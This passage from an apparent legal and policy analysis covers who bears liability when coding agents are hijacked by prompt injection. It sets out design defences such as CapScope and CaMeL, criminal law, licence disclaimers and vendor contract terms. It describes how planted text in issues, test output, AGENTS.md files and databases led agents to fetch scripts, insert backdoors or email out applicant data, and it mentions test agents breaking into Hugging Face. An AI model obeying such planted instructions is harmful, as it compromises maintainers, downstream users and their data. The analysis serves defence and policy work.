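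Hardy asks who was to blame but does not assign legal blame, and goes on to discuss how to redesign the system. Tracing the agent's authority shows whose decisions a court might examine, but it does not prove that anyone was careless or excuse the attacker. Calling the agent a "deputy" also does not settle whether the law should treat it like an employee.

### Design remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. A bot that answers bug reports, for example, usually doesn't need permission to install software. But a tightly restricted agent gets stuck when a task turns out to need more permissions. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents are useful because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them broad access from the start.

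Bouras and colleagues built a system called CapScope that applies least privilege to each step of a coding task. Before the agent reads any project files, a separate model call receives only the user's request and a list of file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software turns this prediction into a limit that the model cannot change. A coordinating agent then divides the work among other agents, giving each only part of the permitted access. The harness checks every action against the permissions of the agent that requested it.

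Suppose a test's output contains a planted instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. The agent running the tests reads the instruction, but it has no permission to edit source files, so the harness blocks the change. Another agent can still edit those files to repair the bug. CapScope is not a full capability system in Hardy's sense, because the model still names files and the harness checks whether the model may use them.

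The researchers compared CapScope with three weaker arrangements, using 75 runs for each.

| Restriction on the agents | Runs in which the attack was carried out | Bugs repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the whole task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

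The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the planted instructions called for actions that a programmer might ordinarily take. CapScope prevented most of the attacks with the loss of only four repairs, but it more than doubled the average time. Part of the delay came from agents that kept retrying blocked actions. The test used one model and five small bugs, so the loss of repairs and the delay could be quite different on a large project. All three successful attacks came through a file called AGENTS.md, which agents load automatically as instructions and which any contributor to the project can alter.

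A stricter approach separates reading strangers' text from taking privileged action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. GitHub built part of this idea into Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read the repository but cannot change it directly, and it has no access to passwords. It submits proposed changes, and after it has finished, separate software checks their type and number, filters unwanted content and removes secrets before applying the changes.

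GitHub acknowledges a "fundamental trade-off" between security and usefulness, because coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and project files. The checks also do not establish that proposed code is safe, so a backdoor in an otherwise permitted pull request could pass them. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, deployers can also configure a workflow to merge pull requests automatically, which removes a later safeguard.

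David C recommends a simpler rule, which came from a discussion on social media, that a model should have only a person's privileges while it is processing that person's text. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The loss might be smaller on a public project, where strangers can usually propose changes from their own copy of the code. An agent working from a stranger's bug report could also propose changes this way, but could not use the project's passwords or publish a release.

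CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses separate models for planning and reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools to use and in what order. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and passes the results along without showing them to the first model. If a user asks for today's schedule to be emailed to the boss, an instruction hidden in the calendar might corrupt the message, but it cannot add another recipient. CaMeL also uses "capabilities", though in a different sense from Hardy's. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes them as records of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these records before it runs a tool.

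CaMeL can make agents much less useful. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, applied it to teams of agents working on professional tasks unrelated to coding. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The protection could also fail when one agent passed work to another. In one demonstration, they hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agents that first handled the data treated it as untrusted, but the coordinating agent then included it in a request to a third agent, which took it for an instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending untrusted data between agents through a separate channel fixed this problem but reduced the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 points on average.

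CaMeL is difficult to apply to programming because an agent often has to read the code before it can plan a change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that coding agents use a model without tools to convert outside code and documentation into a strict format, such as a list of functions with short names. The coding agent would then see only this converted version, without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

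A similar filter could have stopped the Trail of Bits attack. The agent only needed to know that someone wanted Spanish and French versions, and a form with a field for languages would have left no room for the hidden passage. But a report of an occasional crash that describes what the user was doing would be much harder to fit into such a form.

### Who can apply the remedies

Only someone who controls the harness can implement a design like CaMeL or CapScope. For a commercial agent, that is normally the vendor. A deployer with enough skill can add one to an open-source agent, as Bouras and colleagues did by adding CapScope to a toolkit called Pi without changing its internal code. The model developer can train the model to resist planted instructions, but Surapani and colleagues argue that this cannot replace a check outside the model.

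Deployers choose the access tokens, the events that start the agent and whether its changes merge automatically. The platform decides whether a workflow that reads strangers' text can share a cache with one that publishes software. Downstream users control none of these choices. A volunteer who uses a commercial agent can narrow its permissions within the options the vendor provides, but cannot change how the agent processes a bug report.

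## The attacker's liability and why it rarely pays for the loss

The person who planted the text is the easiest party to blame. Existing computer crime law probably covers that person, even if they never logged in to the victim's systems, but judges have had little chance to confirm it. *AI Gone Rogue*, an August 2026 alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish), says no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

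### Causing damage without breaking in

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), set out in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*. One of its offences applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer, which means almost any computer connected to the internet. Only the damage has to be unauthorised, so an attacker who was entitled to post a bug report can still commit the offence. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) singles out this part of the Act because many attacks on AI systems involve no unauthorised access.

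The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar write in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that courts generally do not count the mere disclosure of secrets as damage, so a leak like GitLost would probably fall outside this offence. But a federal appeals court held, in a case about a flood of emails, that a transmission causes damage if it "weakens a sound computer system", and a backdoor does that by creating a hidden way in.

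Courts interpret "transmission" broadly. Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) describes a case in which the defendant inserted code into one computer system and the code eventually reached hand-held computers. The court treated this as a transmission. That ruling could help prosecutors when victims installed a poisoned package long after the attacker planted it.

Whether ordinary English counts as a "command" is less clear. Khanna doubts it in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, while one court has described the term as covering "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". The answer won't matter in many attacks. The English text in the Trail of Bits demonstration and the issue title at Cline were both meant to make the agent fetch a script, which is a program on any reading.

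Albert and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. In an indirect injection, an innocent user sets the AI to work on the planted text, so it is arguably the user who transmits the malicious code. Albert and colleagues see this as a reason for a court to limit liability. But the offence is to *cause* a transmission, and someone who writes an issue so that an agent will download a script has caused the download in the ordinary sense.

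Prosecutors must also prove that the attacker made the transmission knowingly and with the conscious purpose of causing damage. Concealment is good evidence of this. The hidden passage in the Trail of Bits demonstration instructed the agent never to mention the script, and the account that targeted Cline's bot renamed its issue "user error" within minutes. An intruder who claims to have been demonstrating a flaw is harder to convict. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the account that targeted Cline's bot had tried a different attack a day earlier on a test repository that the software company New Relic had opened to bug hunters, which a defence lawyer would certainly bring up.

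### Access after Van Buren

Another CFAA offence punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and obtains information. The Supreme Court narrowed this offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who searched a police database to sell what it contained. The officer was entitled to use the database, so his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under this provision. The court asked whether the person could access the system, or the area within it, which it described as whether the "gates" were up or down.

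Anyone can file an issue on a public project, and the agent then passes the remaining access controls with genuine credentials, so Khanna concludes that nobody has exceeded their access. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that prompt injection is unauthorised access because, like SQL injection, it bypasses restrictions written in code. That argument is mainly about people who trick a chatbot into producing forbidden content, and even there *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) finds it a stretch to call this hacking.

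Agency law may offer prosecutors a better argument. A commentary in JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, argues that delegated authority covers only the purpose it was given for. The commentary is about AI companies whose agents act for users, but the principle suggests that an agent following an attacker's instructions no longer has its user's authorisation, in which case the attacker is the one accessing the computer.

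The problem often disappears later in the attack. A person who uses a backdoor to read files on someone else's machine, or a stolen token to publish a release, has personally gained access without authorisation. Publishing the unauthorised release at Cline would therefore be easier to prosecute than writing the issue title that may have led to it.

### The British offences

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* fits this kind of attack better. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause "a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, or to enable such access, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The wording does not require the offender to operate the computer directly.

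Section 3 covers "any unauthorised act in relation to a computer" by someone who knows the act is unauthorised and either intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. Causing an act counts as doing it, so even if the attacker was allowed to post the text, the prosecution can rely on the unauthorised change to the code. Because recklessness is enough, the attacker also has more difficulty escaping liability by claiming the attack was only a demonstration. An intruder who put a powerful program on thousands of computers without caring what it might do could be guilty without wanting to harm any of them.

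### Acting through an innocent agent

Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, a person who gets someone else to carry out a crime unknowingly is the principal offender, as if they had done the act themselves. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the old English example of *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder because his wife knew nothing about the poison.

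The US federal statute 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) has a similar effect. It makes a principal offender of anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if that person or someone else performed it directly.

The traditional innocent agent is a human being who lacks a guilty mind, such as a young child or someone deceived about the facts. An AI system is not a person in law and cannot have a guilty mind, so the doctrine is an awkward fit in form. This hardly helps the attacker, because if the system is not an innocent agent, it is a tool, and people are responsible for crimes they commit with tools. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction, and the court did not need to treat the program as anyone's agent to do so.

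Unlike that program, a coding agent interprets its instructions and may refuse them or do something unexpected. Khanna thinks its decisions could break the causal chain between the attacker's text and the damage. But the wife in *Saunders* also decided to hand over the apple, and her husband was still liable. Unexpected behaviour matters more for intent than for causation. Suppose an attacker asks an agent to reveal a password and the agent deletes the project instead. An American prosecutor might be unable to prove that the attacker intended the deletion, while a British one could argue recklessness.

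The doctrine applies to the maintainer without adjustment. A maintainer who merges a backdoor believing it is a translation is a deceived human whose act completes the attacker's plan. If the Trail of Bits demonstration had been a real attack, that would have been enough to connect the attacker with the finished change, however a court treated the agent.

### Whether the deployer commits a crime

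The deployer started the agent and gave it the permissions that the attacker misused, but this is very unlikely to be a crime because the deployer did not know what the agent was adding. In a comparable case, the Congressional Research Service says that a user who unwittingly forwards an email with malware attached almost certainly does not make a "knowing" transmission. The deployer was also entitled to change its own code, so it did not break into anything. Charges of aiding or conspiring with the attacker would fail too because, as the law and policy site Just Security explains, courts require deliberate participation in the crime.

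Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company could be liable for recklessness if it tests a model's hacking skills with safeguards off and some connection to the internet, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The CFAA also punishes a person who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional, and a company that believed its agents were confined would deny having intended any access. The alert cites a case in which a court allowed a claim over a carmaker's remote software update that caused unintended damage, but that carmaker intended to access the cars.

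Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), also doubts that a criminal case over such an incident would succeed. The case against an ordinary deployer is even weaker, because it asked its agent to fix a bug, not to attack anything.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), may lead to more investigations, but it does not change the elements of the offences. Cohen and colleagues go too far in suggesting that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier.

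A deployer that keeps distributing a release it knows contains a backdoor can no longer claim that it transmitted the malicious code unknowingly. An American prosecutor would still have to prove that the deployer intended the damage, which would be difficult if it kept distributing the release merely because it was slow or embarrassed.

### Researchers who publish a working attack

Publishing an attack method before a fix exists can help attackers as well as defenders, but it is rarely a crime in the United States. The closest precedent is *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008), in which Boston's transit authority tried to stop students from giving a conference talk on how to ride the subway free. The authority argued that the talk would be a "transmission" of information under the CFAA. The judge thought this was probably wrong, because the statute lists "information" alongside technical terms such as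 "code" and "command". The case then settled, so there is no full opinion. A prosecutor would also have to show that the researcher intended the damage that a reader later caused.

British law is riskier for researchers. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it to commit one of the Act's main offences. A researcher who publishes a ready-made attack on an unpatched product might find it hard to deny that belief.

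Testing an attack is usually riskier than describing it. Albert and colleagues point out that good motives are no defence to intentional, unauthorised access. Many companies reduce this risk with vulnerability disclosure programmes, which give outsiders permission to look for flaws. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and the department can change it. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), the *Van Buren* decision eased researchers' concerns about the CFAA but did not remove them.

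In the Cline case, the researcher adnanthekhan avoided the main legal danger by testing on a copy of the repository. Whether the researcher deserves any blame is a separate question from legal liability, and the answer for the article differs from the answer for the test repository.

The case for publishing the article is strong. Cline left private warnings unanswered for weeks but removed the bot soon after publication, so users might have remained exposed for much longer without the article. The usual objection is that a public explanation lets people carry out an attack they could not have devised themselves, and other projects with similar bots may be slower to react. At Cline, though, the issue aimed at the bot came before the article.

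Leaving the test repository public is harder to defend. From 2 January, anyone could read its trial issues, which contained instructions for the bot to install something called "cline-agent-helper". The issue that later targeted Cline used the same name, which supports Bargury's view that its author copied the method. The public repository gave attackers a tested method without warning users, and keeping it private would have taken little effort. Still, Cline could have removed the bot at any time after the first report. The researcher made a mistake in handling a dangerous method, which is much less serious than intending its use.

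### Why victims seldom recover money

The CFAA lets victims sue the offender for compensation, but under narrower conditions than those for a prosecution. A first offender who intentionally causes damage faces up to ten years in prison if it affects ten or more computers within a year, but damage on that scale is not enough for a civil claim. Most businesses would have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the attack and restoring their systems. A user who spent an afternoon removing an unwanted program would have little to claim alone. Victims must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

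A claimant also needs someone to sue. Bargury could trace the attack on Cline's bot only to a defunct account and an email address, and the logs that might identify an attacker may expire before anyone notices a backdoor.

Identifying the attacker may not help if they live abroad. American courts have applied the CFAA to people abroad who damage computers in the United States, but some countries, including Russia, have no extradition treaty with the United States. Peter Levashov, a Russian who ran a network of hijacked computers, came before an American court only because Spanish police arrested him while he was on holiday. He pleaded guilty in 2018.

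Even an attacker whom the courts can reach may own far less than the victims lost. Prosecutors can sometimes seize the proceeds of a crime. Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, paid extortionists more than $4 million in Bitcoin in 2021, and prosecutors recovered $2.3 million of it that year. They could do this because there was a payment to trace, whereas someone who plants a backdoor may cause heavy repair costs for thousands of companies without receiving anything from them.

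Victims therefore tend to look for a defendant with a known address and money or insurance, usually a company that supplied or ran the agent. They cannot sue under the CFAA for negligent software design, so they have to rely on contract, negligence or product liability law. In a negligence case, the defendant may argue that the attacker's crime relieves it of responsibility.

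## What open source licences and vendor contracts exclude

A victim who sues a software project or an agent vendor instead of the attacker will face standard terms meant to defeat the claim. Open source software is normally licensed without any warranty of quality. Commercial vendors accept some liability to their customers but cap it, often at a year's fees. How well these terms work depends largely on who is suing and how badly the defendant behaved.

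### What the licences exclude

The MIT licence, one of the shortest and most widely used, supplies software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind". A warranty is a promise about quality, and the law adds some warranties to an ordinary sale unless the seller excludes them. Under the licence, the authors and copyright holders are also not liable for "any claim, damages or other liability", whether in contract, tort or otherwise. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, that does not depend on a contract.

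The warranty disclaimer prevents a user from bringing a claim merely because the software contained a backdoor. A negligence claim does not depend on a promise, because the user argues that the maintainer was careless in merging the change. Only the exclusion of damages protects against that claim, so if the exclusion fails in court, the warranty disclaimer gives the maintainer little protection.

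Section 7 of the Apache 2.0 licence, which Cline uses, disclaims warranties and makes the user responsible for deciding whether the software is suitable. Section 8 excludes liability for damages under any legal theory, including negligence, except where the law requires otherwise, such as for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts". Section 9 lets anyone who redistributes the software sell a warranty or support, but only on their own behalf, and they must protect the other contributors from any liability this creates. A company selling a supported version could therefore owe its customers compensation for a backdoor even if the licence protects the maintainer whose agent added it.

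Section 15 of version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) puts the "entire risk as to the quality and performance of the program" on the user. Section 16 excludes damages and protects anyone who modifies the program or passes it on as the licence allows. If local law will not give effect to these sections, section 17 provides for the court to apply whatever law "most closely approximates an absolute waiver of all civil liability". But section 9 lets people receive or run a copy without accepting the licence. A user who only ran an infected program may therefore have agreed to nothing, and the maintainer would then have to argue that the user knew of the risk and accepted it.

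Courts do not enforce liability exclusions so broadly as to protect an attacker who contributed the backdoor, although the MIT licence, read literally, would cover that person as one of the authors.

### Limits in American law

Most American states have adopted the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on sales of goods, which many courts also apply to software. Under these rules, a written disclaimer of merchantability, the implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, must be conspicuous. Licences put their disclaimers in capital letters for this reason, though a federal appeals court said in 2002 that lawyers who think the caps lock key is enough are "deluded". A package manager may install dozens of programs at once, each with a licence file that the user never opens, so the user can reasonably argue that the disclaimer was not conspicuous.

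Even if a court rejects an open source licence's warranty disclaimer, the user may gain nothing. The warranty of merchantability arises only when a merchant sells something, and a sale requires a price, so someone who downloaded a free package containing a backdoor probably never had the warranty. The warranty matters more to customers of a company that charges for software built on that package.

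The Code also lets a supplier exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from the defect, such as lost business, unless the exclusion is unconscionable (grossly unfair). It presumes an exclusion is unconscionable when consumer goods injure someone, but not when the loss is commercial. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a faulty program led a building contractor to submit a bid $1.95 million too low. Washington's Supreme Court still enforced a clause limiting the supplier's liability to the licence fee. A business that lost customer data through a backdoor in free software would find it even harder to show that the exclusion was unconscionable.

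Claimants have a better chance of defeating an exclusion if they can prove serious misconduct by the defendant. Many states do not enforce exclusions against claims of gross negligence, which is a far more serious departure from reasonable care than an ordinary mistake. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court applied this rule to a fire alarm company whose dispatcher had ignored a signal, and extended it to clauses that limit damages to a nominal sum. California does not let a contract excuse fraud or wilful injury, and its Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury either.

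A maintainer who merged the Trail of Bits change after reading the translations but not the lock file would probably keep the licence's protection in these states, because overlooking a changed address in a generated file is at most ordinary carelessness. A maintainer who had received a working demonstration of the attack and still let an agent merge strangers' requests unread would be much more likely to lose that protection. Anyone who knowingly kept distributing the backdoor would be the most likely to lose it.

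Whether an exclusion covers negligence can also depend on its wording. Texas courts require a release from a party's own future negligence to mention negligence expressly. Apache 2.0 does, while the MIT licence mentions only tort and the GPL's exclusion mentions neither. If a Texas court applied the rule to software licences, an Apache project could be protected from a negligence claim over a backdoor when an MIT project with the same backdoor would not be.

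### Consumer law and European limits

Consumer law generally protects people who pay. The US Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act stops a supplier who gives a written warranty on a consumer product from disclaiming implied warranties, but open source projects rarely give written warranties. The European Union's 2019 directive on digital content sets standards for software supplied to consumers, and traders cannot contract out of them. The directive excludes open source software when the consumer pays nothing and the supplier uses any personal data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A consumer could rely on the directive against the seller of a paid app containing the backdoor, but not against the volunteer who gave the component away.

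Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other negligent loss only if the term is reasonable. When a term caps liability at a fixed sum, the court considers the defendant's resources and whether it could have insured against the liability. In *St Albans v. ICL*, a software error led a council to set a local tax too low and lose about £1.3 million. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 but carried £50 million of insurance, and the courts found the cap unreasonable. Since 2015, a separate statute has covered consumer contracts, with a similar ban on excluding liability for death and injury.

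A hobbyist whose agent added a backdoor would probably fall outside the 1977 Act, because the hobby is not a business. A company that distributed the same code would have to justify the exclusion. It could argue that the software was free, and the user could reply that the company had insurance and its own security staff.

German law is stricter about the wording of the licences but lenient towards people who give things away. Nobody can exclude liability for intentional harm in advance, and standard terms cannot exclude liability for gross negligence. The rule on gross negligence is written for consumers, but courts apply much the same standard between businesses. German courts do not enforce the lawful part of an excessive clause, so the MIT licence's blanket exclusion would probably fail completely. The GPL's provision calling for the closest thing to an absolute waiver is unlikely to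 save its own exclusion.

Ordinary statutory law would then apply, and many German lawyers treat free software as a kind of gift. A donor is liable only for intent or gross negligence, and is liable for a defect only if they fraudulently concealed it. The Federal Court of Justice extended these limits to tort claims in a 1984 case about free potato pulp that harmed a farmer's cattle. So a German maintainer who overlooked the backdoor through ordinary carelessness would probably owe the user nothing, even without a valid exclusion.

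### People who never accepted the licence

Suppose a hospital installs a package containing the backdoor and the attacker copies a patient's records. A contract generally binds only the people who made it, so even if the hospital accepted the licence, its exclusion of liability does not stop the patient from suing the maintainer.

The patient would still have to show that the maintainer owed them a duty of care, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. Both obstacles come from tort law and would exist without any licence. The licence alone protects a maintainer against the developers who chose the software but much less against the public, and malicious code in a popular component can harm many people in the patient's position.

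### Whether to shield volunteers

A volunteer who gives software away cannot charge for the risk of a backdoor, and any insurance would cost money that the project does not earn. The volunteer usually does not know who uses the software, and a small package can end up in banks and hospitals that its author never dealt with. If courts held unpaid authors liable for ordinary mistakes, careful people might stop publishing or abandon projects that others still depend on.

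The firms that build on the software earn money from it, and they can choose their components, test updates before installing them and spread the cost of insurance across their customers. Holding them responsible to those customers gives them a reason to pay for security work on the projects they use.

A serious objection to excluding maintainers' liability is that they can prevent the harm more efficiently than their users can. Requiring approval before an agent's changes merge takes a maintainer a few minutes and protects every downstream user, while thousands of companies checking the same lock file would spend far more effort for less protection. This is a good reason to expect maintainers to turn the safeguard on, but a weaker reason to make them pay for the damage. A volunteer with modest savings could not compensate those companies anyway, and the platform could get much of the benefit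 by making approval the default. A maintainer who ignored an obvious danger would still be liable for gross negligence.

The case for shielding developers from liability is much weaker when a company writes the software. Cline gives its agent away under the Apache licence, but it has staff and publishes the product as a business. The licence applies the same terms to such a company as to a student working at weekends. By contrast, the US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects unpaid volunteers of non-profit organisations and government bodies from liability for ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence. A contributor to a software foundation might qualify, but someone running a project alone would not.

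### The European Union's exemptions

In the EU, protection also depends on the supplier's activity rather than the licence. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers, including software producers, liable for certain harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and they cannot exclude this liability by contract. It will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but not free and open source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial ...".

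Supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges for it, or if the supplier requires personal data in return and uses that data for anything other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Putting code in a public repository is not commercial by itself. If a volunteer's package makes a manufacturer's commercial product defective, the injured person can claim from the manufacturer but not from the volunteer. This follows the argument that those who profit should carry the risk. A company that gives away an agent to attract paying customers would have trouble claiming the exemption.

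The exemption covers only liability under the directive. A volunteer could still face a negligence claim under national law, where it would again matter whether the licence's disclaimer is enforceable.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of products with digital elements, places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards" than on manufacturers. A steward is an organisation other than a manufacturer, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open source software intended for commercial use. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties, but it cannot be fined under the Act. Only a legal person can be a steward, so an individual volunteer does not become one by maintaining a popular package. Steward status helps determine who must manage and report a backdoor, but it does not itself entitle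 victims to compensation.

### What agent vendors leave to the customer

Contracts for commercial agents make the customer responsible for checking the agents' work. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business must decide whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, another coding agent vendor, use almost the same words. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs".

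GitHub's older Copilot terms have a similar clause. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes them in *Customer Responsibility for All Code* (2026) as leaving the customer "all responsibility for Your Code", including suggestions the customer puts into it. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, those terms now apply only to business customers who licensed Copilot directly before 5 March 2026, and newer terms for generative AI cover the rest. According to an automated reading in Terms.Law's *Can a Copilot suggestion put GPL code into my proprietary project?*, the newer terms also make the customer responsible for using any suggestion.

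The older wording fits a programmer who accepts a suggestion better than an agent that edits a lock file on its own. Some vendors' terms now cover agents' actions separately. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual subscribers, make the user responsible for "all Actions", including changes to software and interactions with other systems. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do, and require them to provide oversight that suits the task. A separate section on Codex warns only that its code may be subject to third-party licences, so it is unclear whether the clause on agentic features covers Codex.

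Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor, a user who lets the product run code without confirmation assumes "all risks" of running it. An investigator's finding that this setting was on therefore also gives the vendor a contractual defence. In June 2025 Cursor had already added a broader warning that users bear all the risks of using its suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*).

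Like an open source licence, these clauses do not bind a downstream user who never agreed to them.

### Caps on what the vendor pays

A liability cap limits what a customer can recover, even if the customer proves that the vendor broke the contract or was negligent. The caps are lower for experimental features, which Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* treat separately. Customers may therefore have the least protection when an agent is in preview and the vendor has had little time to find its weaknesses.

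| Terms | Most the vendor will pay | Stated exception for the vendor's gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | None |
| Anthropic, business, preview features | The lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees | None |
| Anthropic, consumer | The greater of $100 and six months' fees | None |
| OpenAI, business | Payments in the 12 months before the event | Yes, and for wilful misconduct |
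| OpenAI, business, preview features | Nothing | None in the clause on preview features |

Besides capping liability, Anthropic's business terms exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, goodwill and data. If a deployer spent a month rebuilding its systems and lost several clients, the contract might rule out much of its claim before the cap applies.

Anthropic's terms lack these exceptions, but their liability limits apply only as far as the law permits. California law governs most of its business contracts outside Europe, so the limits in those contracts would not cover wilful injury. OpenAI's express exception is still more useful to a customer, who can rely on the contract without first having to show that public policy overrides it. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) reports the same exception in OpenAI's business terms dated 1 January 2026.

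OpenAI also warrants that its services will work in all material respects as described in its documentation. If, according to the documentation, an agent could not reach the internet without permission, but a hijacked agent did reach it without permission, the customer could claim for breach of that warranty without proving negligence. The liability cap would still apply to an ordinary breach. Under both companies' business terms, disputes go to private arbitration, so a case about a hijacked agent might end without a public ruling that later victims could use.

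### What the indemnities cover

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability, usually including the cost of defending a claim. Agent vendors offer indemnities to business customers, but mainly for intellectual property. Anthropic will defend a paying business against a claim that Claude's output infringes someone's copyright or patent, with some exceptions. The indemnity does not apply if a downstream user sues the business because the output contained a backdoor. OpenAI's indemnity does not cover such claims either.

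According to GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025), the company extended its indemnity to preview software and its outputs in July 2025, with no liability cap. The change covers enterprise customers but not individual users. The announcement does not list which claims qualify, but Terms.Law interprets the defence for AI output as linked to Microsoft's copyright commitment, which suggests that GitHub is mainly protecting customers against accusations of copying.

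Customers also indemnify vendors, and these indemnities can be broader. A business using Claude must defend Anthropic against outside claims related to the business's "Inputs or other data", and the liability cap does not apply to this promise. The terms define inputs as material that the customer or its users submit, so if an agent sends the model a stranger's bug report through the customer's account, Anthropic could argue that the report is the customer's input. If the report hijacked the agent into inserting a backdoor and a victim sued Anthropic, the customer might have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment.

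The deployer could reasonably object to calling the hidden text its submission, since it did not write the text and may have been unable to see it. It could also point out that American courts tend to require clear language before making one party pay for another's negligence. But the contract's stated exclusions cover Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law and breach of contract, and do not mention its negligence.

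OpenAI's wording is less favourable to the deployer. The customer must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to "Customer Content", which covers both the model's input and its output. A backdoor that the model wrote is output, so the indemnity applies regardless of who submitted the bug report. This indemnity is also exempt from the liability cap.

Some suppliers' terms mention unauthorised actions explicitly. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, disclaims liability for an AI agent's actions whether or not they were "authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable", according to terms quoted in *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, a comparison by the security company PromptArmor. The customer must also protect Docker from outsiders' claims over those actions.

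These promises can remove part of the protection an open source licence gives a volunteer. A maintainer on Anthropic's consumer terms agrees to cover, with no stated limit, the company's losses from claims related to the agent's actions. The licence might protect the maintainer from a user's claim, but the user could sue Anthropic instead, and Anthropic could ask the maintainer to pay. Courts might refuse to enforce such a term against an individual, particularly in Europe, where unfair standard terms do not bind consumers. Anthropic might also see little point in pursuing a volunteer. But a maintainer who has read only the project's licence would not know about this risk.

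### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike is testing whether a customer can avoid a contract's liability cap by proving that the vendor was grossly negligent. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent customers a defective software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights and sued for about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer has said that the contract would limit any award to less than $10 million.

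On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike continue, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. The judge held that this allegation and the CrowdStrike president's public admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong" were enough to state a claim for gross negligence. The ruling, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, also allowed a computer trespass claim based on an allegation that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised backdoor.

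The judge dismissed part of the fraud claim. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

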